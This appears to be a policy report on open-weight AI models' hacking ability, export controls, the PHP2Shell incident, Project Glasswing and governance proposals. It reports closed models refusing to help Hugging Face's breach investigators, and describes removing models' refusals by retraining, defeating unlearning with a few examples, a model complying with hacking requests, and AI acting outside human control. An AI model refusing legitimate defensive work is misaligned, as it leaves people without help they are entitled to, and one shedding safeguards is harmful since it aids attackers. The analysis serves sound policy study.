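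These reports come from unnamed insiders, and the chip rule probably did not cause the first delay. The rule took effect only on 19 November, and data centres already serving Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence. Z.ai may have been preparing for the rule or just running late. The longer delays are forecasts that depend on how many licences BIS grants. Moonshot has kept releasing models, and Raschka estimated that its Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind the best closed models.

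### How long these controls can last

If the forecast for Kimi K4 is right, the chip rule would give defenders about six extra months before Moonshot's next leading model. For defense against hacking, that would be a large gain, since recent estimates put open-weight models only about four to seven months behind closed ones. So restricting what developers need before release can probably still give defenders more time. Khawam similarly concludes that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models if governments apply them at the right chokepoints.

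The chip threshold gives a rough idea of how long this could last. In four months, 750 chips running at a full speed of 10^15 operations a second each would perform about 8 x 10^24 operations, roughly a thirteenth of 10^26. If the compute needed for a given result falls sixfold a year, a data centre just below the threshold could train a model equal to one that takes 10^26 operations today about 17 months from now. If the compute needed halves only every 13 months, the slowest rate considered earlier, that would take about four years. Real training runs don't keep every chip fully busy, so both periods would be somewhat longer.

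The rule would still slow a Chinese company that wanted to match the newest American models, because American developers also benefit from better methods and can use far more chips. It may therefore be useful for many years to a government that wants to stay ahead of China, but it will do much less to keep today's hacking ability out of reach.

Chinese chips could shorten the period further. Liang estimated that four Huawei chips do the work of one Nvidia chip, so replacing 10,000 Nvidia chips would take about 40,000 of Huawei's. That would be expensive but possible for a large company if Huawei could make enough chips, which is currently the main obstacle. The United States also gives Chinese developers a stronger reason to buy Chinese chips by cutting off their access to rented Nvidia chips.

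These controls will barely affect people who misuse downloaded models. A group based outside the embargoed countries can rent as many chips as it can afford, and even a Chinese company could run many copies of Kimi K3 without a data centre passing the threshold. The rule also doesn't affect American developers, and no federal export rule stops them from publishing a model much stronger than Ergo, Amazon's open-weight model. If an American open-weight model is the first to reach a dangerous ability, delaying Kimi K4 will not have given defenders any extra time to prepare for it.

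## Preparing defenders before a capability spreads

Export controls may delay the next open-weight model by a few months, but the delay reduces harm only if defenders use it to repair their systems. Anthropic tried to organize such repairs in April 2026, when it gave selected organizations early access to a model with unusual hacking ability. Six months later, an emergency involving the programming language PHP showed how fast software maintainers and website owners could fix a serious problem that AI had helped expose.

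### Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public. The company said the model could find software flaws and write working attack code with little human help, according to Particle.news' *Anthropic Limits Release of Claude Mythos*. It offered defenders access through its Project Glasswing programme, with up to $100 million in usage credits.

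The launch partners in Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* include Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Fortune (2026) reported that roughly 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also got access and could scan both their own systems and open-source code.

Early finds included a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD and a 16-year-old one in the video software FFmpeg. By 2 June, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, or about 200 per partner in eight weeks. A flaw stays dangerous until somebody writes a fix and users install it, so the total does not measure how much safer anyone became.

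Anthropic then added about 150 organizations, for a total of around 200. That still left out nearly every hospital, water company and small business. Most of them write little software, and the programme could help them indirectly, since a fix to Linux protects everyone who installs it. The programme did less for organizations with custom software that only their own staff maintain.

The organizations that joined in June also had less time to prepare. Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 in late August. If that model matched Mythos Preview, as Anthropic's researchers judged, the first partners had about 20 weeks before anyone could download a similar model, and the June group had about 12. Epoch AI's hacking index suggests both groups had longer.

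Some observers doubted Anthropic's motives. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* compares the restricted release with OpenAI's 2019 decision to hold back GPT-2. It says the Mythos restriction has "elements of a publicity stunt", but accepts that the caution may be justified. A company gains from describing its product as too powerful to sell. But other companies soon used AI-assisted research to find serious flaws in widely used software too, most visibly in PHP.

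### A problem that PHP's developers already knew about

PHP runs on the servers behind about 70% of websites. It is free, open-source software. A small team maintains it, partly with money from the nonprofit PHP Foundation.

PHP limits how much memory each request to a server may use. If a request reached the limit at the wrong moment, PHP could leave data half-finished and later treat it as valid. An attacker could use the resulting corruption to run code on the server without logging in. A developer working for the foundation noticed the first signs of this in 2024, while fixing a different fault.

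The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) calls the delay that followed "a structural failure". The security team drafted several repairs, but each had a drawback, such as breaking existing websites or requiring changes to many outside extensions. The team worked by consensus and struggled to choose. Nobody had shown that a real attack was possible, so other problems seemed more urgent, and work on the fix stalled and restarted for months.

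In 2026, researchers using AI supplied the missing proof that the 2024 problem could be exploited. The foundation had already arranged a scan of PHP with Claude Mythos, which evidently did not settle the question. It then joined Patch the Planet, an OpenAI programme, through which the security firm Calif began an audit on 30 July. On 11 August, Calif reported an attack that exploited the problem, and OpenAI independently reported the same underlying cause. Another company, Wiz, reported another method of attack on 24 August.

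The researchers also found a related flaw, in which PHP could reuse memory left over from an earlier visitor's request. The two flaws became known as PHP2Shell. Each scored 9.2 out of 10 for severity, according to EconoTimes' *PHP Moves Security Fixes Forward After Vulnerability IDs Leak* (2026).

### The leak and the first attacks

Publishing a patch shows attackers where the flaw is. The foundation therefore gave the fixes first to the biggest web hosts, which agreed to keep them secret, and planned to publish them on 22 October.

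At about 15:00 UTC on 20 October, the flaws' reference numbers began circulating online, and the team brought the release forward by a day. Daniel Scherzer, who had joined the foundation in September, submitted the changes at 6:30 in the morning after four hours' sleep, according to PHP Architect's *The PHP Podcast 2026.10.22* (2026). The updates came out at 13:40 UTC on 21 October. EconoTimes' *PHP’s Emergency Fixes Highlight Reliance on Limited Security Staff* (2026) reports that a volunteer, Ondřej Surý, prepared installable packages.

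Somebody knew about the flaws before the leak. Amazon runs decoy servers to catch attackers, and one recorded an attempt to use PHP2Shell on 17 October, according to a statement quoted in *PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026). Amazon could not tell how the attacker had learned of it. *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) suggests that the details were either stolen or discovered independently.

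Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, saw thousands of attempts in the ten hours before the announcement and tens of thousands in the 45 minutes after it. Constantin (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* that it had seen millions by the next day. Japanese banks and airlines took services offline, and European governments disconnected some of their servers.

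Very few of the attempts worked. Thomas Caspers of Germany's cyber agency said his staff had expected attackers to move much faster. One explanation, from the computer scientist Steve Bagley, is that an attacker's requests have to reach the same slot on a server, but on a busy site other visitors' requests keep changing the order.

A laboratory in Delft had recorded more than 50,000 attempts to exploit PHP2Shell by 26 October, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. Adel Karimi, who works on security at the AI company Perplexity, had confirmed 35 successes, all against decoys that Karimi had configured to be easy targets. Three days later, Greig's *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* (2026) reported that the security firm GreyNoise had seen at least six successes.

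The most serious report is Dream Research's *Chained PHP2Shell Exploit Roots 25 Servers, including US Government Servers* (2026). Dream says an apparently Chinese attacker combined PHP2Shell with a Linux flaw to take full control of 25 servers in the United States, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea, and then got into the internal network of an organization affiliated with the US government. Dream also found Claude Code and an AI hacking tool on the attacker's machines, so the attacker had AI help available, but it is unclear how much difference it made. These claims call for some caution because Dream found the evidence with a product it was promoting, and Palo Alto Networks had to retract its own claim linking PHP2Shell to an attack on a European agency.

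Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asked in December whether the security industry had overreacted. Taking banks offline looks excessive in hindsight because the attacks mostly failed, but on 20 October nobody knew how reliable they would become. The security firm Trail of Bits has since built an attack that works on ordinary server settings, according to its chief executive, and has kept it private. Criminals with that tool on the day of the release could have done far more damage. Whittaker credits the outcome to both the early distribution of patches and luck, and the evidence doesn't show how much each contributed.

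### How the repair compares with a gap of 4 to 7 months

Open-weight models trail closed ones at hacking by 4 to 7 months. One difficult repair can take much of that time, as the dates from the PHP emergency show.

| Date | Event | Days since the first report of a working attack |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | A PHP developer notices the memory problem | At least 19 months before |
| 11 August 2026 | Calif reports a working attack | 0 |
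| 17 October | First known attempt by an outsider | 67 |
| 21 October | PHP releases the patches | 71 |
| 22 October | Two hosting companies report patching their main services | 72 |
| 24 October | An attack succeeds against a decoy server | 74 |
| 29 October | Deadline for US federal agencies to patch | 79 |
| 19 November | PHP patches seven more critical flaws | 100 |

The November release mattered because one of the seven flaws it patched came from an incomplete fix for PHP2Shell (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*). Four days later, *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* (Arghire, 2026) reported another flaw that reopened the same route. Even so, the sequence from first report to follow-up patch took 100 days, about three weeks less than the lower estimate of the gap.

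That comparison makes the defenders look better than it should, because the gap begins when a closed model gains a new ability, and defenders still have to find the flaws after that. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview 197 days, or about six and a half months, before the PHP patches. By 21 October, anyone had been able to download GLM-5.3 for nearly eight weeks. GLM-5.3 might not have been able to find PHP2Shell, but website owners could hardly have relied on that.

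Professional hosts can install a patch very quickly, and a single host can protect thousands of customers who have never heard of PHP2Shell. *Reclaiming the PHP2Shell* (Jadin, 2026) reports that Reclaim Hosting updated all its shared and managed services within a day, and DreamHost updated its entire network by 22 October.

The patches covered only PHP 8.2 and later, so owners with older versions had to upgrade first, which can break a site's own code. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that many servers run outdated versions. Nine days after the patches were released, Whittaker wrote that the flaws still threatened millions of unpatched websites and servers. Their owners were in some ways worse off than before, since attackers could now use the patches to find the flaws. GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox relied on the same kind of delay.

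Skilled people were in shorter supply than warnings. Between July and October, the PHP security team published 15 flaws and worked through more than 100 reports that turned out to be invalid, duplicated or impossible to reproduce. From 11 August, everyone working on security at the foundation made PHP2Shell their top priority, and they eventually worked through weekends and around the clock. A project with one volunteer could not have done this. If a maintainer can repair five serious flaws a month and AI tools report twenty, sixty known flaws will be waiting after four months. Scanning the code earlier or with a better model would only lengthen the queue.

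Funding maintainers would therefore probably prevent more attacks than spending the same money on more scans. Whittaker notes that reports to the PHP Foundation are rising while its number of contributors stays about the same, and that large technology companies don't pay their share. The $100 million in Glasswing credits is useful, but maintainers can't use credits to hire more people.

### Keeping cryptographic findings secret

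A software company can often fix a flaw with one update. Weaknesses in cryptography are harder to repair because the same method may be built into browsers, bank cards and government systems that all have to keep working together. Replacing it can take years, so researchers who find a weakness have a stronger reason not to disclose it.

AI developers sometimes find a security flaw early enough to publish it. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described how Claude, working with one researcher, had effectively halved the key strength of HAWK, a proposed American standard for digital signatures. Nobody had deployed HAWK, and its designers withdrew it the next day.

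Later findings led to secrecy. In early December, The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to pause their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The companies had told the government about weaknesses they had discovered. *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on 5 December, did not announce a pause. The companies said that the findings posed no immediate threat to the public, that they had restricted access to them, and that they were adding protections to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

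The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, 2026). She argues that nobody can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. The PHP case offers some support for this, since Calif and OpenAI reported the same underlying problem on the same day. But both were examining PHP around the time of the same OpenAI programme, so rivals working separately might take longer to repeat a discovery.

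Withholding the details of a particular attack gives the owners of vulnerable systems time to replace them, provided somebody tells the owners enough to begin. A pause in research at two American companies delays that warning and does not stop a foreign laboratory from finding the same weakness. The companies' choice to withhold results and continue the work is easier to defend than a pause, although outsiders cannot check whether the threat is as distant as the companies say.

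### Defenders who need an open-weight model

Someone investigating a break-in has to read the intruder's code and work out what it does, which a filter can misclassify as preparing an attack. After an intrusion at Hugging Face in July 2026, closed models reportedly refused to help with much of the investigation, so the investigators used an open-weight model instead. Hugging Face hosts model files for a large part of the AI industry, so these were well-known users with a reasonable claim to be trusted.

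Developers could solve part of this problem by keeping a list of investigators approved in advance and relaxing the filters for them. Glasswing shows that a company can run such a list for a few hundred organizations. A small firm that discovers an intruder on a Saturday night will not be on it and can't wait for approval. A downloaded model is available immediately, and the firm can give it stolen passwords and customer records without sending them to another company. Officials also can't switch it off, the way the Commerce Department in effect switched off Mythos 5 in June.

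These advantages are a good reason not to ban open-weight models in general. They are a weaker reason to publish the first model that reaches a new level of hacking ability, because much investigative work, such as explaining a suspicious script, doesn't need the strongest model. A defender could use last year's open-weight model for that while maintainers use a closed model to find and fix new flaws.

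Open weights would not have shortened PHP's delay much, because the developers already suspected the problem in 2024 and could not agree on a fix.

### Defences that work whoever built the model

A patched server resists an attack whether the attacker used Claude, Kimi K3 or no AI. Filters and account bans protect people only from misuse of the models that have them. Governments that expect hacking ability to spread should therefore prioritize automatic updates, replacing software that no longer gets patches, and keeping important machines off the public internet. Dream's attacker began with exposed firewall management pages, which the firewalls' owners could have closed to outsiders before anyone knew about PHP2Shell.

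Separating a network into parts helps even against unknown flaws. If an intruder who takes over a web server cannot reach the payroll system from it, the organization has more time to notice the intrusion. But these basic measures take money and staff time, and many of the organizations left out of Glasswing have little of either.

In biology, the closest equivalent is screening DNA orders. Laboratories commonly buy made-to-order DNA from specialist companies. A company that screens compares each requested sequence with a database of genes from dangerous organisms and checks who the customer is. If the software finds a worrying match, a specialist asks what the customer wants the DNA for and can refuse the order. Screening works the same way whether the customer got the idea from a textbook, a closed model or a downloaded one.

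Screening has depended heavily on companies' goodwill. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, promise to screen orders, and the group has estimated that they hold about 80% of the world's commercial capacity. A determined buyer would look for a company outside the group. The US government's April 2024 framework told federally funded researchers to buy only from companies that screen, but it did not bind companies that sold to private customers. In May 2025, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it.

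The screening software can also miss threats. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) used AI to design altered versions of harmful proteins on a computer, without making any of them. Some screening programs failed to recognize many of the altered versions. The researchers told the software suppliers before publishing and limited the details they made public. Updated software caught most of the altered versions, though not all. With one update, a supplier could protect every laboratory order that passed through its software, much as Reclaim and DreamHost protected their customers' websites.

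Screening DNA orders would be a stronger defence if governments required it of every seller, tested sellers with harmless trial orders and extended the requirement to machines that let laboratories make DNA themselves. It would still leave gaps, because a group could obtain some dangerous organisms from nature without ordering DNA.

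## Proposals for oversight when many actors hold the capability

Software patches and DNA screening protect people whichever model an attacker uses. Policy researchers disagree about how far governments should rely on such defences and how hard they should try to keep dangerous models away from attackers.

### Denying access

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes a detailed case for keeping AI that could help with mass-casualty attacks away from terrorists and small pariah states. It proposes three layers of control.

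The first layer of oversight covers high-end AI chips. Sellers would need a licence naming the chips, the buyer and any planned transfer. Officers would visit data centres, and tamper-evident cameras would show whether the chips were still there. New firmware could also determine which country a chip is in by timing signals from several known points, and shut the chip down if it is in the wrong country.

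The second layer protects model weights from well-funded terrorist groups and from employees who might leak them on principle. Hendrycks and colleagues would not try to secure American companies against China's best spies, because that could take years and would drive out Chinese researchers, who make up more than a tenth of the research staff at most American AI companies. The proposal also includes an international ban on publishing the weights of any model as capable as an expert virologist.

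Model safeguards are the third layer. Filters would block dangerous requests, but a virologist who had proved their identity could get answers that an anonymous user could not.

The best argument for this approach is that nobody can undo a publication. The layers also don't have to be perfect. If each one independently stopped 80% of attempts, fewer than 1% would get through all three. But if one developer published a comparable model, that would remove the second and third layers for everyone, and 20% of attempts would get through.

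### How long denial can last

Toner replies that such controls become more intrusive and less effective as a given ability gets cheaper. Chip controls can limit how many companies build clusters of several hundred thousand chips, but they can't stop someone from setting up eight graphics processors in a basement.

Besides accepting short delays, Toner suggests lengthening the adaptation buffer through better forecasting. Suppose a dangerous ability appears in a closed model in January and in a downloadable one in July, giving defenders six months to adapt. If tests had shown the previous October that the ability was coming, defenders would have had nine months, without anyone delaying a release.

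Hendrycks and colleagues call nonproliferation "not a permanent solution to malicious use" and would use the time to strengthen infrastructure and stockpile protective equipment, although Toner reads them as wanting to deny access indefinitely. So their disagreement with Toner is about how much intrusion a delay justifies, which depends on what defenders can finish in time. Open-weight models recently trailed closed ones at hacking by four to seven months. PHP's maintainers took 71 days to produce a patch after the first report of a working attack, but a universal flu vaccine, one of the defences Toner suggests, would take far longer than seven months.

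### Resilience, and why governments neglect it

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan emphasize defence even more. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they object that denial relies on a single chokepoint. If someone finds a much cheaper way to train models, the whole policy fails, and a country that depended on it will have few other defences. Resilience, by which they mean the capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it, spreads the work of defence among many organizations.

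Kapoor and Narayanan also worry about how far restrictions would go. Limits on AI companies mostly burden people who haven't attacked anyone, and presidents can impose them without going through Congress. They ask supporters of restrictions to say in advance whether they would also restrict open-weight models, require approval for every release or stop researchers from moving abroad.

Their main historical evidence comes from fuzzers, programs that search software for flaws on a scale no human can match. Anyone can download one, yet fuzzers have mostly helped defenders, who have better access to their own code. The comparison is encouraging but incomplete, because a fuzzer only finds flaws, whereas Kimi K3 took over a whole simulated company network by itself in one of its ten runs.

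Kapoor and Narayanan admit that governments have underinvested in resilience. Resilience needs legislation, money and cooperation between agencies, and they don't think the US federal government is good at any of these, whereas restricting a few companies takes one order from the president. This is a serious problem for their position, because a country could reject restrictions in favour of resilience and then never fund the resilience. They accept that limits on access may help in the short run, so in practice their position is close to Toner's.

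### Avoiding, defending against and remedying harm

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) offers a way to plan these defences. It defines adaptation as reducing the harm expected from an AI ability, taking as given that the ability exists and who has it. It divides the route to harm into five steps: a developer creates the ability, it spreads, somebody uses it dangerously, the use causes some initial harm, and that harm has wider effects. Most AI law addresses the first two steps, while adaptation addresses the other three by avoiding dangerous use, defending against the initial harm or remedying its effects.

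One of their examples is a terrorist group that uses AI to attack critical infrastructure. If the target is a power grid, the three kinds of measure might look like this:

- **Avoid.** Countries agree to track and prosecute such groups, and grid operators get better at spotting intruders early. Fewer groups try, and some have to give up.
- **Defend.** Operators use AI to find and repair flaws before attackers do, and warn each other about new methods. An attack takes place but the lights stay on.
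- **Remedy.** Hospitals have backup generators, and crews have practised restarting the grid. The power fails, but fewer people die.

It helps to reduce the number of attacks, their success rate and the deaths per success together, because the effects multiply. Suppose, hypothetically, that 20 groups a year attack a grid, 10% succeed, and each success kills 100 people, for 200 expected deaths a year. If a new open-weight model triples the number of attacks and doubles the success rate, expected deaths rise to 1,200. If better preparation then halves all three factors, expected deaths fall to 150, fewer than before the model came out.

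Halving each number would be hard. Bernardi and colleagues warn that AI may create problems faster than institutions can respond, and note that societies took decades to act on smoking after the dangers were widely understood. They don't claim that their example measures are the right ones. Their framework helps a government notice that it has no plan for restarting the grid, but it doesn't show whether money would be better spent on such a plan or on repairing software.

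### Where adaptation may fail

Toner concedes that adaptation may fail if AI progresses very quickly, or if someone discovers a technique that suddenly makes published models much better at hacking. Such a discovery would leave no time to adapt, because attackers would already have the weights.

The argument for adaptation also doesn't cover AI models that act outside human control. Toner notes that societies have often had to adjust to criminals with better tools but have no experience with machines more capable than people. Bernardi and colleagues do apply their framework to a gradual loss of control. They suggest human approval for important decisions and the power to remove AI systems from critical roles, but these measures depend on people still being able to remove the systems.

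Hendrycks and colleagues treat this danger separately. They expect rival states to deter each other from racing toward superintelligence by threatening to sabotage each other's projects. Whether or not this deterrence would be stable, it concerns a small number of very large data centres. Overseeing the biggest developers is therefore still useful after older capabilities have spread, and Toner thinks chip controls could work reasonably well for that.

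### Objections to the nuclear model

In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn reject the nuclear comparison that underlies much of the case for denial. They give three reasons. AI has far more civilian uses than nuclear technology. It has no input as easy to withhold as enriched uranium, since smugglers already move advanced chips and better methods reduce the need for them. Its strategic value also rises gradually with its performance, whereas a country either has a nuclear weapon or doesn't.

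The point about inputs is the strongest, and falling training costs support it. The point about gradual value is more persuasive for competition between states than for terrorism, where a model may matter because it gets an attacker past one obstacle.

Horowitz and Kahn would rather copy bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets common standards for air travel. That could work well for companies that want to sell AI to hospitals or banks. But airlines follow aviation standards partly because they need permission to land in other countries, and no similar requirement restrains a criminal with a downloaded model.

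Hatz, who reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, defends the comparison on different grounds, arguing that it is useful to learn that a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI, as with the limits of material accounting.

### Putting the controls in the chips

If software is too easy to copy and alter, governments could try to control the hardware that runs it, as Gomes proposes. Ansari rated the feasibility of 20 hardware controls and found that those most needed to verify an international treaty are the least developed.

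Some monitoring is possible now. In tests on cooperative data centres, software could tell AI training from other work with 95% accuracy, using signs such as power use and network traffic. No one had systematically tested it against people trying to disguise their work. A meter inside the chip would be harder to fool and would take up little room. One design uses 10,000 security blocks with fewer than 40,000 transistors each, which together equal about 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors on an Nvidia H100.

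Time is a bigger obstacle. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop such controls, and that enough chips would have them four years after that, which makes at least five and a half years in total. If the computation needed for a given result falls sixfold a year, a model that takes 10^26 operations today would by then take about 5 x 10^21, or two months on a single fast chip. At the slowest rate considered earlier, a halving every 13 months, it would still take about 280 chips running for four months. Neither rate is certain to last that long, but chip controls seem likely to arrive too late to contain today's abilities. They would be more useful for checking an agreement about the largest training runs of the 2030s.

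Gomes replies that controls can help without covering every chip. The Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out ozone-depleting chemicals, also allowed years for the transition. A chip without an internet connection could carry a licence that expires, and slow down if its owner fails to renew it. The comparison with the ozone treaty is weaker for old equipment, because an old chip, unlike an old refrigerator, can become more dangerous as people publish better models that it can run.

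### Conditions before publication

Other researchers would intervene just before a developer publishes a model's weights, the last point at which it still has control. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) proposes tiers of release that depend on how safe a developer can show its model to be. Anyone could download most models. Only approved researchers could download a riskier model with clear scientific value, much as UK Biobank gives approved scientists access to medical data. Others could experiment with the model in a closed environment without getting the weights.

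Approved downloads are risky because a single dishonest or careless recipient can make the model public. Bernardi and colleagues mention that Meta's Llama leaked online a week after the company began giving it to researchers on request. The closed environment is safer for a model that would do serious harm if it leaked.

Z.ai, which publishes the GLM models, helped write a set of conditions for releasing models, the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). The framework sorts models into three zones. A developer can publish a green model, must restrict or stage the release of a yellow one, and should hold back a red one. The zone depends on the model's abilities, who might use it, where they might run it, and how well society could withstand the harm. A model could therefore become safer to publish after hospitals and utilities have repaired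 their systems.

Under this framework, an open-weight model should count as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one, because the developer can't monitor its use. Developers should also test what a skilled attacker could make the model do by retraining or editing it. Tse and colleagues report that training on as few as ten unrelated examples has defeated leading methods for making a model forget dangerous knowledge. Leaving the dangerous material out of the original training data works better, although users can still supply it later.

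Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages, letting selected security partners test it before publishing the weights. But Z.ai decides which zone its models belong in, and no outside body can overrule it. The framework also recommends lighter checks for models well behind the best closed ones. As closed models improve, an ability that once called for careful testing could get only a simple check, unless it crosses one of the framework's fixed red lines.

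### The bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals in Congress that would give the US government some control over the release of AI models. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for testing advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

The FRONTIER Act is the least demanding of the three. Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced it in July, according to Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The Foundation for American Innovation explains that the original version would have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures. Representative Lori Trahan has since revised the bill, and it now sets no binding federal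 safety standards.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026) had also called in September for independent monitors inside AI companies. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and one Republican in the House, would put government evaluators inside the companies. It would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm other people, and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would not start for 18 months, more than twice as long as open-weight models have recently lagged behind closed models at hacking.

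A power to block releases would fill a gap, since CAISI could not have delayed Kimi K3 whatever its tests had found. It would be most effective against an American company that planned to publish a dangerous model, and much weaker against Moonshot. The regulator might stop American companies from hosting or selling Kimi K3, but it could not stop Moonshot from publishing the weights in China.

Whether the bills cover small developers depends on the thresholds they set. The June draft that led to the FRONTIER Act covered only "frontier developers" with more than $50 million in gross revenue, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Only developers with more than $500 million had to publish a full safety framework, ArcaMax reports. Z.ai, with 2025 revenue of $105 million, would have exceeded the first threshold but fallen well below the second. A start-up with $20 million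 would have had no duties as a frontier developer, even if its model were equally capable. A revenue threshold spares small companies a lot of paperwork, but a law meant to prevent attacks also needs a test based on what the model can do.

None of the bills would do much about someone who alters a published model at home, although a regulator could require developers to test the effects of such alterations before release, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. The SAFE AI Act's liability rule might not help victims either, because a hacker who directs a model to attack a hospital intends the result.

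### Liability and safe harbours

Hendrycks and colleagues propose extending developers' liability to deliberate misuse. If someone used a model to help make a weapon of mass destruction, the law would presume its developer partly responsible. They argue that developers know more than officials about the latest precautions and would keep improving them to avoid paying.

Liability could ruin a small company that publishes its model's weights, since it can't control what others do with them. A safe harbour would limit a developer's liability if it had taken certain precautions, such as testing a maliciously altered version of the model and giving defenders early access. This would work only if small companies could afford the precautions, perhaps because a government institute did the testing for free. Developers would also be tempted to take only the listed precautions, so officials would have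 to update the list often.

A safe harbour gives a foreign publisher with no American assets little reason to change, because it can already ignore most American lawsuits. People who misuse a model are unlikely to have enough money to pay for the damage.

### Restricting Chinese developers or working with China

*Test, Standardize, Restrict* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, proposes a policy specifically for Chinese models. It recommends gathering better evidence about the models for government and industry to use, and acting directly to weaken the companies that make them. It argues against both banning the models and ignoring the risks. It accuses the companies of smuggling American-designed chips, using overseas data centres to get around export controls and distilling American models.

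Test results would help businesses choose which models to trust. CNAS notes that one DeepSeek model agreed to every request for help with hacking and online scams in CAISI's tests, while comparable American models refused nearly all of them. The difference matters less with determined attackers, who can remove a model's refusals. Restricting chips and distillation could give defenders more time to prepare for these attackers, but only if the attackers use Chinese models.

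Hendrycks and colleagues also see room for cooperation. The United States worked with both the Soviet Union and China on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons out of self-preservation, and neither Washington nor Beijing would gain from a terrorist group having an expert AI virologist. Under an agreement not to publish such models, China's government could stop Chinese companies from releasing them, which no American law can do. In China, the scholar Huang Li has proposed a similar ban.

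Nuclear history suggests that the CNAS plan could make cooperation harder. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of nuclear technology, because it saw the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. According to Hatz's review, Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once each superpower could devastate the other and both gained from stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. Chinese officials will be suspicious if a government that openly wants to weaken their companies asks them to hold back those companies' models.

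Starting modestly, by sharing information about would-be attackers as Chan suggests, seems more realistic than a treaty. Hatz describes research by Ding on nuclear safety, which found that sharing complex technology takes a lot of trust because each side risks exposing secrets. Sharing information about attackers would reveal much less. It could also expose people who alter models, which an agreement about publication would not.

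### Who each design reaches

The table shows how far each proposal would probably reach in practice.

| Design | Foreign publisher | Small developer | Someone who alters a published model |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI proposals | Mainly its business in the United States | Depends on the final thresholds | Hardly at all |
| Liability with a safe harbour | Only if it has American assets | Yes, if it can afford the precautions | Rarely |
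| CNAS plan | Chinese companies, through chips and access to American models | Only Chinese ones | No |
| US–Chinese agreement on publication | Chinese companies, if Beijing enforces it | Only in the two countries | No |
| Z.ai's release conditions | Only publishers that volunteer | Only volunteers | Only through testing before release |
| Controls in new chips | Yes, if it trains on those chips | Only for large training runs | Rarely, because removing refusals takes so little computing |

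The last column is the weakest, but it combines two groups that the law can treat differently: companies that alter a model and sell it, and people who remove a model's refusals in private and sell nothing. The companies have customers, bank accounts and reputations, and Gomes points out that the European Union's revised product liability rules can make them responsible for harm the altered model causes. People who act in private are much harder to find.
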